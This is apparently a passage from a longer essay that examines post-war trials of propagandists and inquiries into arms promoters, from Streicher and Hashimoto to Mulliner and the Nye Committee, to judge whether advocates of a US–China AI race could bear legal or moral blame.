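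The International Military Tribunal, a court of American, British, French and Soviet judges, tried the German leaders at Nuremberg in 1945 and 1946. Its charter, which the website Famous Trials reproduces, defined crimes against peace as planning, preparing, starting or waging a war of aggression or a war that broke treaties, or joining a common plan to do so. The charter did not mention propaganda, but a prosecutor could argue that "preparation" included it, because newspapers prepare a country for war much as arms factories do. The indictment's four counts were conspiracy (Count One), planning and waging the wars (Count Two), war crimes (Count Three), and crimes against humanity, such as exterminating or persecuting civilians (Count Four). American judges held further trials at Nuremberg until 1949, and a second international tribunal tried Japanese leaders in Tokyo between 1946 and 1948.

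The outcomes for the four defendants whose words mattered most to their cases were as follows.

| Defendant | Main work | Crimes against peace | War crimes or crimes against humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julius Streicher | Publisher of an antisemitic weekly | Acquitted | Convicted |
| Hans Fritzsche | Radio commentator and Propaganda Ministry official | Acquitted | Acquitted |
| Otto Dietrich | Press chief of the German government | Acquitted | Convicted |
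| Kingoro Hashimoto | Army officer, plotter and political writer | Convicted | Acquitted |

### Julius Streicher and the extermination of the Jews

Streicher published *Der Stürmer*, a newspaper devoted to hatred of Jews, from 1923 to 1945. Until 1940 he was also the Nazi Party's regional leader in Franconia. The prosecutors charged him under Counts One and Four.

The International Military Tribunal's *Nuremberg Judgment* (1946) dealt with Count One against Streicher in a single paragraph. He supported Hitler's main policies, but he did not belong to the inner circle and attended none of the conferences at which Hitler explained his decisions, and there was no evidence that he knew of the policies that led to war. The judges acquitted him on this count because they could not connect him with the plan to wage war. They did not discuss whether two decades of *Der Stürmer* had made Germans more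 willing to fight, which suggests that they thought the answer would make no difference.

The evidence on Count Four instead concerned Streicher's actions and writings against Jews. He had directed the boycott of Jewish businesses in April 1933, was responsible for the demolition of the Nuremberg synagogue in August 1938, and spoke publicly in support of the pogrom that November. His newspaper, which reached a circulation of 600,000 in 1935, began to call for the annihilation of the Jews as early as 1938. An article of May 1939 demanded a "punitive expedition" to kill the Jews of Russia. The evidence also included 26 articles published between August 1941 and September 1944 that demanded extermination outright, twelve of them written by Streicher.

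Streicher swore that he had known nothing of the mass killings. The judges inferred that he had, mainly from his reading. He received the *Israelitisches Wochenblatt*, a Jewish newspaper, and its issues of summer and autumn 1942 gave figures for Jews deported and killed, including 700,000 in Poland. He also sent his press photographer to the ghettos of the East in the spring of 1943, during the destruction of the Warsaw ghetto. Earlier that year he had written that Hitler's prophecy of the destruction of world Jewry was coming true. In November 1943 he quoted the newspaper's statement that the Jews had virtually disappeared from Europe, and added, "This is not a Jewish lie." The inference is strong because he had received the reports and told his readers that they were accurate, so it doesn't depend on what someone in his position ought to have known.

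The judges convicted him of inciting murder and extermination while Jews in the East "were being killed under the most horrible conditions", and sentenced him to death. By the time he wrote the worst of the articles, he had already lost his post in Franconia. On this count, then, a man could be guilty without any power over policy. The judgment also names no killer who acted because of something he had read in *Der Stürmer*. It says more generally that Streicher's poison had led thousands of Germans to follow the policy of persecution and extermination. (The judges in the Rwanda media case, half a century later, had to separate these questions more carefully.)

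Streicher's crime was to call for the extermination of a whole people while he knew that others were carrying it out. His name is therefore unsuitable as a general label for harmful advocacy, and a critic who calls an AI executive a new Streicher accuses him of inciting mass murder. The comparison also doesn't fit the complaint against race advocates, which is that they make conflict between states more likely. The court found Streicher not guilty on the charge closest to that complaint.

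### Hans Fritzsche and the limits of a subordinate's guilt

Fritzsche resembles a modern political commentator much more closely. He discussed the week's events on his own radio programme, "Hans Fritzsche Speaks". He was also a government official who joined the Propaganda Ministry in 1933, took charge of its Home Press Division in December 1938, and ran its Radio Division from November 1942. Many observers thought he was in the dock as a substitute for his minister, Joseph Goebbels, who had killed himself in May 1945. The prosecutors charged Fritzsche under Counts One, Three and Four.

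The International Military Tribunal accepted that propaganda had served the wars, finding that a vigorous press campaign had preceded each major act of aggression. It also found that Fritzsche had told Germany's 2,300 daily newspapers how to treat the actions against Bohemia and Moravia, Poland, Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union. But he had not decided what the campaigns would say, and the judges called him "merely a conduit to the press". Dietrich, the Reich Press Chief, turned directives from Goebbels and other ministers into instructions, which Fritzsche read out at a daily press conference. In February 1939, for example, shortly before Germany took over Bohemia and Moravia, Fritzsche passed on an order that had originated in the Foreign Office to draw attention to Slovakia's efforts for independence.

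He had more freedom at the Radio Division. Towards the end of the war he was the ministry's only authority on radio and wrote the daily instructions himself, though under Goebbels's personal supervision. But he never became important enough to attend the conferences where Hitler planned the wars. He testified, and nobody contradicted him, that he had never had a conversation with Hitler. The judges also found no proof that anyone had told him what the conferences decided, so they acquitted him on Count One.

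They gave two reasons, lack of control and lack of knowledge, and did not say which mattered more. The difference matters outside a courtroom, because a messenger who knows that his message prepares the way for an invasion is hardly innocent just because somebody else wrote it, while one who does not know may have a good excuse even if he wrote it himself.

On the remaining counts, the prosecution argued that Fritzsche had deliberately falsified the news to arouse passions that led Germans to commit atrocities. Some of what he broadcast was false. He reported, for instance, that no German submarine had been near the British passenger liner *Athenia* when it sank in September 1939, although one had torpedoed it. But Fritzsche got this information from the German Navy, and the judges thought he had no reason to doubt it. They required proof that he knew his statements were false and did not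 find any.

In his antisemitic broadcasts, he said that Jews had caused the war and that their fate had turned out "as unpleasant as the Führer predicted". But he did not urge anyone to persecute or kill them, and he had twice tried to have *Der Stürmer* suppressed. The judges concluded that he did not intend to incite atrocities and that his aim was "to arouse popular sentiment in support of Hitler and the German war effort".

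That last remark comes from the part of the judgment about atrocities, and it explains only why Fritzsche had not incited them. A defender of race advocacy might quote it to show that rousing the public for a national struggle is no crime, even when the struggle is an aggressive war, but that reads too much into it. The prosecutors had not charged Fritzsche or Streicher under Count Two, which covered the planning and waging of the wars, so the judges never had to decide whether a broadcaster who knowingly promotes an aggressive war to the public is helping to wage it.

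Iona Nikitchenko, the Soviet judge, thought Fritzsche's guilt "fully proven". His dissent, in the International Military Tribunal's *Trial of German Major War Criminals*, begins with the importance of propaganda to the Nazi state. Hermann Göring had testified that modern war depended on military operations, economic warfare and propaganda. Nikitchenko added that systematic lying was as necessary to Hitler's plans as making weapons, and that the regime would never have given control of the radio to a secondary figure. Soviet diplomats soon made a similar case at the United Nations for a ban on war propaganda. But Nikitchenko's argument could not settle the majority's doubts, which were about what Fritzsche himself had known and decided, not about whether propaganda mattered.

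Nikitchenko's points about knowledge are harder to dismiss. He cited a report by Alfred Rosenberg, later the minister for the occupied East, as proof that Fritzsche had learned of the plan to attack the Soviet Union when the two met. The majority's findings on Fritzsche do not mention this report. Nikitchenko also relied on Fritzsche's own testimony that by May 1942, while serving with the Sixth Army, he knew of the order to execute captured Soviet political officers. And he read the broadcast about the Jews' "unpleasant" fate as a sign that Fritzsche knew of the extermination, since Hitler had predicted their annihilation. The majority was probably entitled to doubt that the broadcast showed this, because a propagandist may repeat his leader's prophecy without knowing how far it has come true. On the Soviet plan, the dissent is more convincing, unless the majority had reason to distrust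 Rosenberg's report. However, Nikitchenko was not an impartial critic, since he had treated the guilt of the leading Nazis as settled before the trial.

The American chief prosecutor, Robert Jackson, also regretted some of the acquittals. *Russian Judge Dissents* (1946), a brief report in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle, says that he named the banker Hjalmar Schacht and the diplomat Franz von Papen, but does not say that he mentioned Fritzsche.

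In early 1947, not long after Fritzsche was freed, the German denazification court in Nuremberg sentenced him to nine years' hard labour. The occupying powers had set up these courts, which sorted people into five groups, from major offenders to the exonerated, and could impose penalties without proof of an international crime. Time reported that the sentence was for "political crimes against the German people", and that he also lost his property, his civil rights and the privilege of ever owning a car again. Nuremberg.media's *Nuremberg Tribunal Hears Case of Hans Fritzsche* (2021) says that he was sentenced for promoting antisemitism and went free in 1950 after his sentence was reduced.

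The German court applied a graded standard of political responsibility rather than trying him for aggression, so its judgment did not reverse the Allied acquittal. Under that standard, he could still bear heavy responsibility for what he had said. A critic of race advocacy wants to make a similar kind of judgment, although the sentence of nine years' hard labour goes far beyond blame.

### Otto Dietrich and the power to approve

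Dietrich, who had given Fritzsche his instructions, stood trial in the Ministries Case, the American court's trial of senior officials that ended in April 1949. The judges convicted him of crimes against humanity and of membership in the SS, a criminal organisation, but acquitted him of crimes against peace. They sentenced him to seven years in prison.

The court convicted Dietrich of persecution. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Hitler's Press Chief Found Guilty Of Aiding Campaign Against Jews* (1949) quotes its finding that his press department had directed a "well thought out campaign" to arouse hatred of the Jews. The judges accepted that Goebbels might have inspired much of the campaign, but they still held Dietrich responsible because he "approved and authorised every release".

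Fritzsche and Dietrich both passed on other people's ideas, but Dietrich's department sent nothing to the newspapers without his consent. Because he had the authority to withhold it, he could be guilty of a campaign he had not invented. This distinction is sensible, and it does not depend on a speaker's fame. Fritzsche was well known on the radio, but on the evidence the majority accepted, he had much less say over the message than Dietrich did.

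Dietrich's acquittal on the aggression count shows that high office and a role in propaganda carried little weight by themselves. The same judges explained what guilt required most clearly in the case of Karl Ritter, the liaison officer between the Foreign Office and the military high command. They wrote in the full ruling (Legal Tools, *Judgment*) that his efforts "undoubtedly contributed to the waging of these wars". But they acquitted him because there was no proof that he knew the wars were aggressive, and "such knowledge is an essential element of guilt". By that standard, a speaker is not guilty merely because their words helped to bring about a war.

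The judges in the Ministries Case also tried to answer the complaint that only the losers were on trial. They said it would be unjust to hold Germans to standards that could not apply equally to officials of the Allied powers and every other nation. The trials fell short of this principle. The Soviet Union had attacked Poland and Finland in 1939, yet it supplied a judge at the main trial and none of its officials stood trial there. The principle is still right, and it should apply equally to American and Chinese speakers.

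### Kingoro Hashimoto and the promotion of war

Of the four, only Hashimoto was convicted of crimes against peace. He was a Japanese army officer with extreme nationalist views. The Tokyo judges found him guilty of conspiracy to wage aggressive wars (Count 1) and of waging aggressive war against China (Count 27), and sentenced him to life imprisonment.

According to the International Military Tribunal for the Far East's *Verdicts*, after the early years of the conspiracy "it was mainly as a propagandist that he figured" in it. The judges said that he had made the Japanese people covet their neighbours' possessions and had stirred up support for a war to seize them. He had also called for an alliance with Germany and Italy, denounced the treaties that stood in Japan's way, and supported a great arms build-up so that Japan could get what it wanted by force or threats. The prosecution's exhibits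 included his book *The Second Creation*, which had reached a fourteenth edition by January 1941, according to the tribunal's record of the hearing (International Military Tribunal for the Far East, 1947).

No judgment against a German propagandist treats promoting war itself as part of the guilt in this way. Hashimoto's message also differed from Streicher's, because Hashimoto was urging his country to conquer others. If any post-war case supports punishing people who talk a nation into war, it is Hashimoto's.

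But Hashimoto had done more than write. He had been a principal in two plots to overthrow the cabinet in 1931, and a party to the plot of May 1932 in which Prime Minister Inukai was assassinated. He had also helped to plan the Mukden Incident, the staged attack of September 1931 that gave the Japanese army its pretext for seizing Manchuria. The judges reasoned that because he had plotted that seizure himself, he was "fully apprised" that the war against China was aggressive. He later commanded troops in China.

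The judges acquitted Hashimoto of waging war against the United States, Britain and the Netherlands because they found no evidence that directly connected him with those wars, although he had advocated force against all Japan's neighbours and *The Second Creation* was on sale in the year Japan attacked the three countries. They therefore treated his propaganda as a contribution to a conspiracy that he had helped to form, but not as waging the wars that followed. They did not say in their verdict whether his writings would have been enough to convict him on Count 1 if he had never joined a conspiracy.

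The Tokyo court might have faced that question in the case of Shumei Okawa, a writer and theorist of Japanese expansion who had also taken part in plots, but the judges found him mentally unfit to stand trial. The court convicted Sadao Araki of conspiracy partly for "inciting and preparing the Japanese people for war" through his speeches and control of the press. His case is less useful as a test because he was a general and a cabinet minister, and as Minister of War he had supported the occupation of Manchuria.

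A similar pattern appears in the convictions of Germans who had worked in propaganda and were found guilty of crimes against peace. Rosenberg edited Nazi newspapers and wrote *The Myth of the Twentieth Century*, which sold more than a million copies. The judgment in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* mentions these works in its account of his career, but its section on crimes against peace describes his part in planning the attack on Norway and the occupation of the East. The International Military Tribunal convicted Walther Funk, a former senior official of the Propaganda Ministry, on Count Two for his economic preparations for war.

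The Tokyo judgment is also a weaker precedent than it looks. The judges were divided, and the Indian member, Radhabinod Pal, would have acquitted every defendant. Critics have long objected that the court used a single conspiracy, running from the late 1920s to 1945, to link people who often disagreed with or barely knew one another. This objection applies less to Hashimoto, since the evidence placed him in particular plots, but it would apply strongly to any attempt to treat all race advocates as one conspiracy because they use the same phrases.

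The Tokyo judges acquitted General Iwane Matsui of waging aggressive war because the prosecution had not offered evidence from which they could infer that he knew the war was criminal. He had commanded the army that captured Nanking in 1937, and they convicted him of failing to stop the massacre that followed. If leading an army in an aggressive war was not enough to convict him without that knowledge, making speeches in favour of one could not have been enough either.

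### The leadership requirement and Russian propagandists

Later law has made it harder to convict a propagandist of aggression. In 2010 the member states of the International Criminal Court (ICC) agreed on a definition of the crime. It covers planning, preparing, starting or carrying out an act of aggression that manifestly violates the UN Charter, but only by a person "in a position effectively to exercise control over or to direct" a state's political or military action. This leadership requirement also applies to accomplices, so a private person who urges a leader to commit aggression cannot be guilty of instigating it, as they could be for most other crimes.

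The American judges at Nuremberg had in some trials used a looser test of whether the defendant could shape or influence policy. A national security adviser might meet either test. A newspaper owner whom the president listens to might meet the older one, but probably not the newer one unless he could effectively direct what the government did.

There are good reasons for a limit like this. Soldiers, civil servants and taxpayers all contribute to a war, but it would be unfair to hold each of them responsible for a decision that a few people made. The limit also keeps the court's task manageable. But people below the top are not necessarily blameless. A famous broadcaster who knowingly promotes an invasion to the public has done something seriously wrong, even if he never attends a cabinet meeting.

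Russia's war against Ukraine has put the requirement under pressure. The ICC can't try Russians for aggression unless the UN Security Council refers the case, because Russia is not a member of the court and nationals of non-members are exempt from this charge. Russia can veto a referral. The United States and China are also non-members with a veto.

To fill this gap, Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, signed an agreement on June 25, 2025 to create a special tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine. Its statute keeps the leadership requirement. To convict a television presenter there, a prosecutor would have to prove that the presenter effectively helped to direct the Russian state. Even a presenter close to the Kremlin might only be following its instructions, as Fritzsche followed Dietrich's. The executives who run the state networks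 would be more plausible defendants, though their influence over the news does not amount to control over the army.

Ukraine's own courts have more scope to prosecute propagandists. In 2024 its Supreme Court held that ordinary fighters cannot commit the Ukrainian offence of waging aggressive war, but that people with substantial influence over state affairs can. Ukrainian law also has separate offences of war propaganda and of justifying Russia's aggression, which apply to speakers who are not leaders, and prosecutors have brought cases against well-known Russian broadcasters in their absence. These are national prosecutions by a country under attack, so they provide little evidence of what an international court would accept.

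In 2024 the International Federation for Human Rights and several Ukrainian organisations asked the ICC's prosecutor to investigate Russian officials and media figures for hate speech against Ukrainians, as a form of persecution. Persecution is a crime against humanity, so unlike aggression it has no leadership requirement, and the court has jurisdiction over such crimes committed in Ukraine. Streicher and Dietrich were convicted on the same charge. No international court is known to have convicted a Russian propagandist of aggression.

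### What a race advocate could share with the defendants

The post-war cases depended mainly on what the defendants knew, what position they held, what they said and when they said it. An essayist, a technology executive and a government official who promote an AI race may each resemble the defendants in some of these respects, though seldom in the same ones.

The knowledge requirement is the greatest obstacle to accusing race advocates under this standard. Hashimoto knew of a plan to seize another country's territory because he helped make it, and Streicher knew of a massacre. There is no public evidence that the United States or China has a plan to wage an aggressive war over AI for a race advocate to know about. Some advocates, including Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks, do know that a race is dangerous. But the postwar courts convicted people of aggression only if they knew that their government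 intended a crime, and knowing that a policy may end badly does not meet that test. Knowledge of the danger may still support moral blame, but for a different wrong, such as recklessness.

Officials are the most likely to meet the position requirement. A president or a close adviser who sets chip policy can also influence decisions about force. Executives direct companies, and their influence on the state can be large but is usually indirect. Schmidt's work on the federal AI commission might count under the older test of influence but not under the ICC's test of control. An essayist with no public office has neither influence nor control, unless he is writing on behalf of someone who has either.

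The content of most race advocacy bears little resemblance to what these courts condemned. Hashimoto urged his readers to take other countries' possessions by force. The typical race advocate wants his own country to build better models and deny chips to a rival. Such demands may be provocative, but they most closely resemble Hashimoto's support for more armaments, which the judges mentioned only because he wanted the weapons for conquest. The Nuremberg judges acquitted Schacht, who financed German rearmament, because it was not proved that he knew the weapons were meant for conquest.

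Speaking early is a somewhat weaker defense for the advocates than it might seem. Streicher's conviction depended on the killings being under way when he called for them. But under the Tokyo conspiracy count, speeches made years before a particular war could incriminate the speaker if they served an existing plan. Without such a plan, these precedents don't make early talk about a contest with a rival criminal.

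An official could have all these features. Suppose that a government has secretly decided to bomb a rival's data centres without any lawful ground. To prepare the public for the attack, a minister who took part in the decision gives speeches saying that the country must win the AI race whatever it takes, but never mentions bombs. He would have the knowledge and position that Fritzsche lacked, and his speeches would be part of preparing an act of aggression, even if they used the same words as harmless speeches about semiconductors. An essayist who praised the speeches in a magazine without knowing of the decision might be naive, but the post-war judges would have had no reason to convict him.

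For real advocates of an AI race, Fritzsche's report about the *Athenia* is a more useful comparison than anything Hashimoto did. If an essayist repeats an official estimate that China is about to overtake the United States in AI, and the estimate turns out to be wrong, he can say, as Fritzsche could, that he had no reason to doubt his source. He loses that excuse once someone gives him a reason to doubt it. An executive whose staff write alarming claims about China for his signature needs a better excuse, because he can refuse to release them, as Dietrich could, even if he did not think of them himself.

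## Promoting armament as distinct from promoting war

Race advocates ask for data centres, chips and better models, so they have more in common with people who campaigned for battleships than with Hashimoto. Courts and public inquiries examined several promoters of armament between 1921 and 1948. The courts refused to treat arming a country as a crime in itself. The inquiries could not convict anyone, but they objected to certain methods of promoting arms. Some of those methods are easier to imagine in the AI debate than a plan of conquest is.

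### Hjalmar Schacht and German rearmament

Schacht, who financed Hitler's rearmament, was president of the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, from 1933 to 1939, and for part of that time also minister of economics and plenipotentiary for the war economy. According to the United Nations' *Historical Review of Developments relating to Aggression* (2003), which summarises the post-war judgments, he used these posts to pay for arms with long-term loans and short-term notes, stockpile raw materials and plan how industry would mobilise for war. In 1935 he wrote to Hitler that everything else should come second to the armament programme.

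The Nuremberg judges accepted all this and thought his early work explained how Germany had become a strong military power so quickly. But they held that "rearmament of itself is not criminal under the Charter", according to the official text reproduced on the history website PHDN. To convict him, they needed proof that he had rearmed Germany "as part of the Nazi plans to wage aggressive wars".

The earlier judgment gave little argument for this rule, but the judges in the High Command case, a later American trial of senior German officers, explained their reasons. They held that states may defend themselves and so may keep armed forces, and that international law set no general limit on how far a nation could arm. Without an aggressive purpose, they saw "no evil inherent in a nation making itself militarily strong". Their example was Switzerland, which was heavily armed for its size and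 wanted peace.

Schacht's guilt therefore depended on whether he knew what the weapons were for, and there was considerable evidence that he did. The judges said that his knowledge of German finance put him in a "peculiarly good position" to see that Hitler's economic policy was "consistent only with war as its object". In November 1938, after Germany had taken Austria and the Sudetenland, he boasted in a speech that the armament he financed had made German foreign policy possible.

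In Schacht's favour, he had begun to urge limits on rearmament in 1936. He resigned as economics minister in 1937 after Hitler accused him of upsetting his plans, and lost the presidency of the Reichsbank in 1939 after its directors asked for drastic cuts in arms spending. The judges remarked that if Hitler had followed Schacht's advice, Germany would not have been ready for a general European war. Schacht said that he had wanted only a strong country that others would treat as an equal, had tried to slow rearmament once he understood Hitler's purpose, and had later joined plots against Hitler. The Gestapo arrested Schacht in 1944, and he spent the rest of the war in a concentration camp.

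The judges acquitted Schacht because the prosecution had not proved his knowledge beyond a reasonable doubt. Nikitchenko dissented again. In a passage that PHDN also reproduces, he pointed out that shortly before leaving the ministry, Schacht had told Göring that he did not think they could differ on economic policy. Schacht also testified that the two had disagreed only over "matters of procedure". Nikitchenko had a point, since a banker can object to rearmament because it causes inflation without objecting to war.

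The acquittal is defensible as a criminal verdict but says little about Schacht's moral responsibility. A man who was that well placed to see what the weapons were for, and who kept financing them for years, was at the very least reckless. The judges drew this distinction themselves in the case of Franz von Papen, who had used intrigue and bullying to undermine the Austrian government. The charter did not make "offences against political morality" criminal, they said, "however bad these may be". German courts were not much harder on Schacht in the end. TIME's *Germany* reported his acquittal by a denazification court at Lüneburg when he was 73, his fourth by its count. (A court in Stuttgart had sentenced him to eight years in a labour camp in 1947, but he won on appeal.)

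### The managers of Krupp and IG Farben

In 1948 American judges at Nuremberg considered whether industrialists had committed crimes against peace by making Germany's weapons. The defendants were 12 officials of Krupp, the steel and arms company, and 23 of the chemical company IG Farben.

The Krupp judges dismissed these charges as soon as the prosecution finished presenting its evidence. They reasoned from the case of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister from 1942. The main tribunal had found that Speer's arms production helped the war effort only as other industries did, and that he did not wage the war himself. If that was true of the man in charge of all German arms production, it had to be true of one company's managers. Anderson (1948), the presiding judge, described the defendants as private citizens who had produced "armament for profit", and did not think this made them guilty.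 The court added that it was not giving industrialists general immunity, since different evidence could have led to a conviction.

In the IG Farben case, the prosecutors argued that the managers must have known from the scale of rearmament that Germany intended to attack. The judges replied that the managers were chemists and salesmen, and that nobody had shown they knew how far the whole programme had progressed. Nor had anyone shown that they knew what weapons the neighbouring countries had, which mattered because "effective armament is relative". Hitler had also lied to the public about his intentions. The judges said they had tried not to view the managers' conduct in hindsight. They added that if supporting the war effort was enough for liability, they could find no principle that would spare the farmer who grew more food or the housewife who saved fats for munitions.

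In *United States v Krupp* (1948), the judges convicted eleven of the twelve defendants of enslaving prisoners, plundering occupied countries, or both. Thirteen of the IG Farben defendants were also convicted of plunder or the use of slave labour. They were imprisoned for these crimes, not for arming Germany.

An AI executive could not use exactly the same excuse as the IG Farben managers. He is an expert in the technology, and he can usually compare his models with Chinese ones because both sides publish results. But his knowledge would matter only if his government were planning an aggressive war. These cases also did not concern advocacy. The managers' crime, if they had committed one, would have been making things, and the judges used Schacht's speeches only as evidence of his state of mind, so they had no reason to ask whether a person can promote armament dishonestly.

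### H. H. Mulliner and the naval scare of 1909

Critics of the arms trade have long treated H. H. Mulliner, manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, as the classic scaremonger. *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, on the campaigning website Arming All Sides, gives the traditional account. Mulliner's factory was short of work, so he told the Admiralty that Germany was secretly speeding up its naval programme. The resulting scare led to massive spending and mutual suspicion, which helped bring on the First World War. The article adds that Winston Churchill later admitted the claims were entirely false.

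The Admiralty's files suggest a less simple story, according to the historian Matthew Seligmann in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*. In May 1906 Mulliner did write that Krupp was expanding its works at Essen and installing machinery to make more heavy guns. This was broadly true, and useful because guns and their mountings took longer to build than a battleship's hull, but the Admiralty already knew it. A senior officer noted on the letter that he would like confirmation "from an unprejudiced source". When Mulliner wrote again in 1908, the director of naval intelligence said that Mulliner had merely confirmed earlier reports.

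Mulliner seems to have been fairly careful in 1906. *Armoury of the World*, a cable in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, quotes a letter to the Admiralty that is almost certainly his, since the date and subject match. The writer warns that Krupp might be able to produce far more than all of Britain, but gives two possible explanations, that Germany expected to need the guns or that Krupp's directors hoped to "capture the whole of the armament trade of the world". He would have left out the second explanation if he had been trying only to cause alarm.

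The scare came from other reports. Britain expected Germany to have thirteen modern battleships and battle cruisers by the spring of 1912, against eighteen of its own. In October 1908 the British naval attaché in Berlin confirmed a newspaper report that Germany had ordered two ships from the next year's programme about six months early. The Admiralty then feared that Germany might have seventeen or even twenty-one. Crowds demanded eight new battleships with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and the government eventually ordered eight.

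Admiral Tirpitz, the German navy minister, admitted in March 1909 that he had promised two contracts in advance, but said he had done it to get a better price. One of the yards had then started work early to avoid laying off its men. Britain's previous attaché later wrote that he had told the Admiralty about the commercial motive in August 1908. His superiors nevertheless assumed Germany was trying to deceive them, and overestimated how quickly German yards could finish a ship. Germany had ten of these ships by the spring of 1912.

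The Admiralty made a bad forecast from accurate reports, and Mulliner played only a small part in it. He claimed a larger one. According to Papers Past, he wrote to the newspapers in December 1909 that his meetings with ministers in February had led the government to accept his conclusions. Seligmann's account is more reliable because it rests on what officials wrote to one another at the time, though he is rather charitable to the Admiralty in calling its worst-case thinking prudent.

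Mulliner had a commercial interest. In July 1909, an MP complained in Parliament that valuable machinery at Coventry stood idle because the factory had no orders for heavy gun mountings (Hansard, 1909). The Admiralty discounted Mulliner's reports because of this interest, but it trusted Sir Trevor Dawson, a director of the rival arms company Vickers, which also stood to gain from a larger navy. Dawson had been a naval officer, and he had inspected a shipyard in Danzig from the ice after its managers refused to let him in.

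No court or inquiry punished Mulliner. He had left the Coventry works by August 1909, when he took his complaints about the Admiralty to *The Times*. A Royal Commission on the private manufacture of arms examined his case again in 1935. According to Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial* (2014), the industry's critics told the Commission that arms firms were likely to create war scares to sell more weapons. The Commission recommended closer government control but declined to recommend abolishing private manufacture.

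### The League of Nations and its six objections

The Covenant of the League of Nations had already declared in 1919 that the private manufacture of munitions was "open to grave objections", a phrase quoted in the Qatar Digital Library's *File 1355/1917 Pt 5 'Arms Traffic Convention.'*. In 1921 a League commission wrote the objections down. According to the critics, arms firms had:

1. fomented war scares and persuaded their own countries to adopt warlike policies and buy more arms;
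2. tried to bribe officials at home and abroad;
3. spread false reports of other countries' military and naval programmes to stimulate spending;
4. influenced public opinion by controlling newspapers;
5. formed international rings that played countries off against each other;
6. formed trusts that raised the price of arms.

This list of objections, which included misleading the public, was not the League's verdict on the industry, though people have often cited it as one. A British minister told Parliament in 1926 that the report only tabulated the objections "without expressing any opinion on their force" (Hansard 1926). In 1934 the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, complained about a widely read pamphlet, *The Secret International*, which presented the objections as the commission's conclusions. He said that the commission had also listed considerations on the other side, had reached no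 final conclusion, and did not appear to have heard any evidence (Hansard 1934).

The commission therefore proved nothing against any firm, and no penalty followed. Its list is still useful because it shows what contemporaries thought an arms maker could do wrong. Soviet diplomats later made the same complaint about the armaments press. The list's first objection, taken literally, applies to any company that asks its government to buy more weapons. The third, which applies only to companies that lie, is much easier to defend as a ground for blame.

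### William Shearer at the Geneva naval conference

In the summer of 1927, the United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. William Shearer, an American publicist for a bigger navy, gave reporters there naval statistics and anti-British material, and urged them to oppose any agreement that would leave the American fleet behind. He took credit when the conference failed in August.

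The public learned who had paid Shearer only because he sued three American shipbuilding companies in 1929 for about $250,000 in unpaid fees. They had already paid him about $50,000 for his work at Geneva and for lobbying in Washington. President Hoover condemned the arrangement, and a Senate subcommittee called Shearer and the companies' executives to testify. The executives admitted paying him but said they had sent him only to observe.

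The hearings established that shipbuilders had secretly paid Shearer as a propagandist at talks on limiting warships, but not that he had wrecked the talks. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones with heavier guns, and the two governments could have failed to agree even without Shearer. They reached an agreement in London three years later.

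Hoover's statement contains a better rule than the League's list. He said any American was free to express an opinion and make open propaganda, but people with a financial interest in naval contracts should not secretly try to influence the public in favour of larger armaments or defeat the government's efforts to limit them. He objected to secret advocacy by people with a financial interest, not to advocacy of a bigger navy in itself. No prosecution followed, and Shearer and the shipbuilders suffered mainly in reputation.

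### The Nye Committee

Gerald Nye, a Republican senator from North Dakota, led a much larger investigation of the munitions industry from 1934 to 1936. His committee held more than ninety hearings and questioned about two hundred witnesses, including the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. and members of the du Pont family. Many Americans had come to believe that bankers and "merchants of death" had pushed their country into the First World War.

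The committee proved that American companies had bribed officials in Latin America and China, that the submarine builder Electric Boat and Britain's Vickers had divided the world market between them, and that shipbuilders had avoided competing for navy contracts. It did not prove the charge that had made it famous, and it conceded in its report that the evidence did not show that munitions makers alone had started wars. It still thought it dangerous to leave companies with a selfish interest free to "goad and frighten nations into military activity".

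A majority of the senators wanted the government to take over much of the arms industry, but Congress ignored this. Instead, the Neutrality Act of 1935, passed during the hearings, required arms exporters to register and obtain licences. The committee lost its support in early 1936 after Nye accused the late President Wilson of lying about what he knew of the Allies' secret treaties. Many historians think the hearings also strengthened American isolationism at a time when Germany was rearming. If so, exaggerating the guilt of people who promote arms can also be dangerous.

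### A standard for the promoters of arms

Neither the League nor the Senate set out to define when a promoter of armament deserves blame, but their complaints suggest three grounds:

1. *False alarm.* The speaker says that a rival is arming faster, or for a worse purpose, than he has good reason to believe.
2. *Concealed sponsorship.* The speaker hides from his audience that he, or whoever pays him, will profit if they agree.
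3. *Sabotage of negotiations.* The speaker uses deception or secret payments to make talks on limiting arms fail.

The wording allows honest opposition, so a senator who thinks a treaty is a bad bargain may say so and vote against it. It also does not matter whether the rival became alarmed or a war followed, since Shearer's conduct was wrong even if the conference would have collapsed without him.

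This standard fits race advocacy much better than Article 20(1) does, because each of its grounds can apply to someone who wants a larger budget but not a war. An AI company that paid an apparently independent commentator to attack talks between Washington and Beijing would be doing what the shipbuilders did in 1927. OpenAI signed its submission to the Action Plan, so the submission does not break the rule against concealment, however often it mentions China.

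However, the standard has much less authority than a treaty clause. The grounds for blaming arms promoters come from untested accusations, a presidential statement and two Senate inquiries, and the conduct they describe was mostly legal. That matters less for moral blame than for punishment, because lying to the public and hiding who pays you are wrong even if no treaty prohibits them. The inquiries add examples of how people did these things when the subject was armament.

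They also concentrated on companies. A government can raise a false alarm as easily as Vickers could, and a navy ministry wants a larger budget as much as a shipbuilder wants orders. To be fair, the standard has to cover officials and unpaid enthusiasts as well, although the second ground will seldom apply to them.

### Churchill's warnings

Blaming people for raising an alarm is difficult because some alarms are justified. In the 1930s Churchill, then out of office, repeatedly warned Parliament that Germany was building an air force in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. In November 1934 he said the German air force would match Britain's within about a year and might be nearly twice as large by 1937. Stanley Baldwin, soon to be prime minister again, disputed the figures. In March 1935 Hitler told two British ministers that his air force had already caught up, and in May Baldwin admitted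 he had been wrong about the pace of German expansion.

Churchill was right that Germany was rearming fast and that Britain was doing too little in response, but he was less reliable on the details. Hitler's claim of equality was a boast, and some of Churchill's own estimates of German strength were too high. He also said that a week or ten days of intensive bombing could kill or maim 30,000 to 40,000 people in London. The bombing of 1940 was terrible, but far less concentrated than that.

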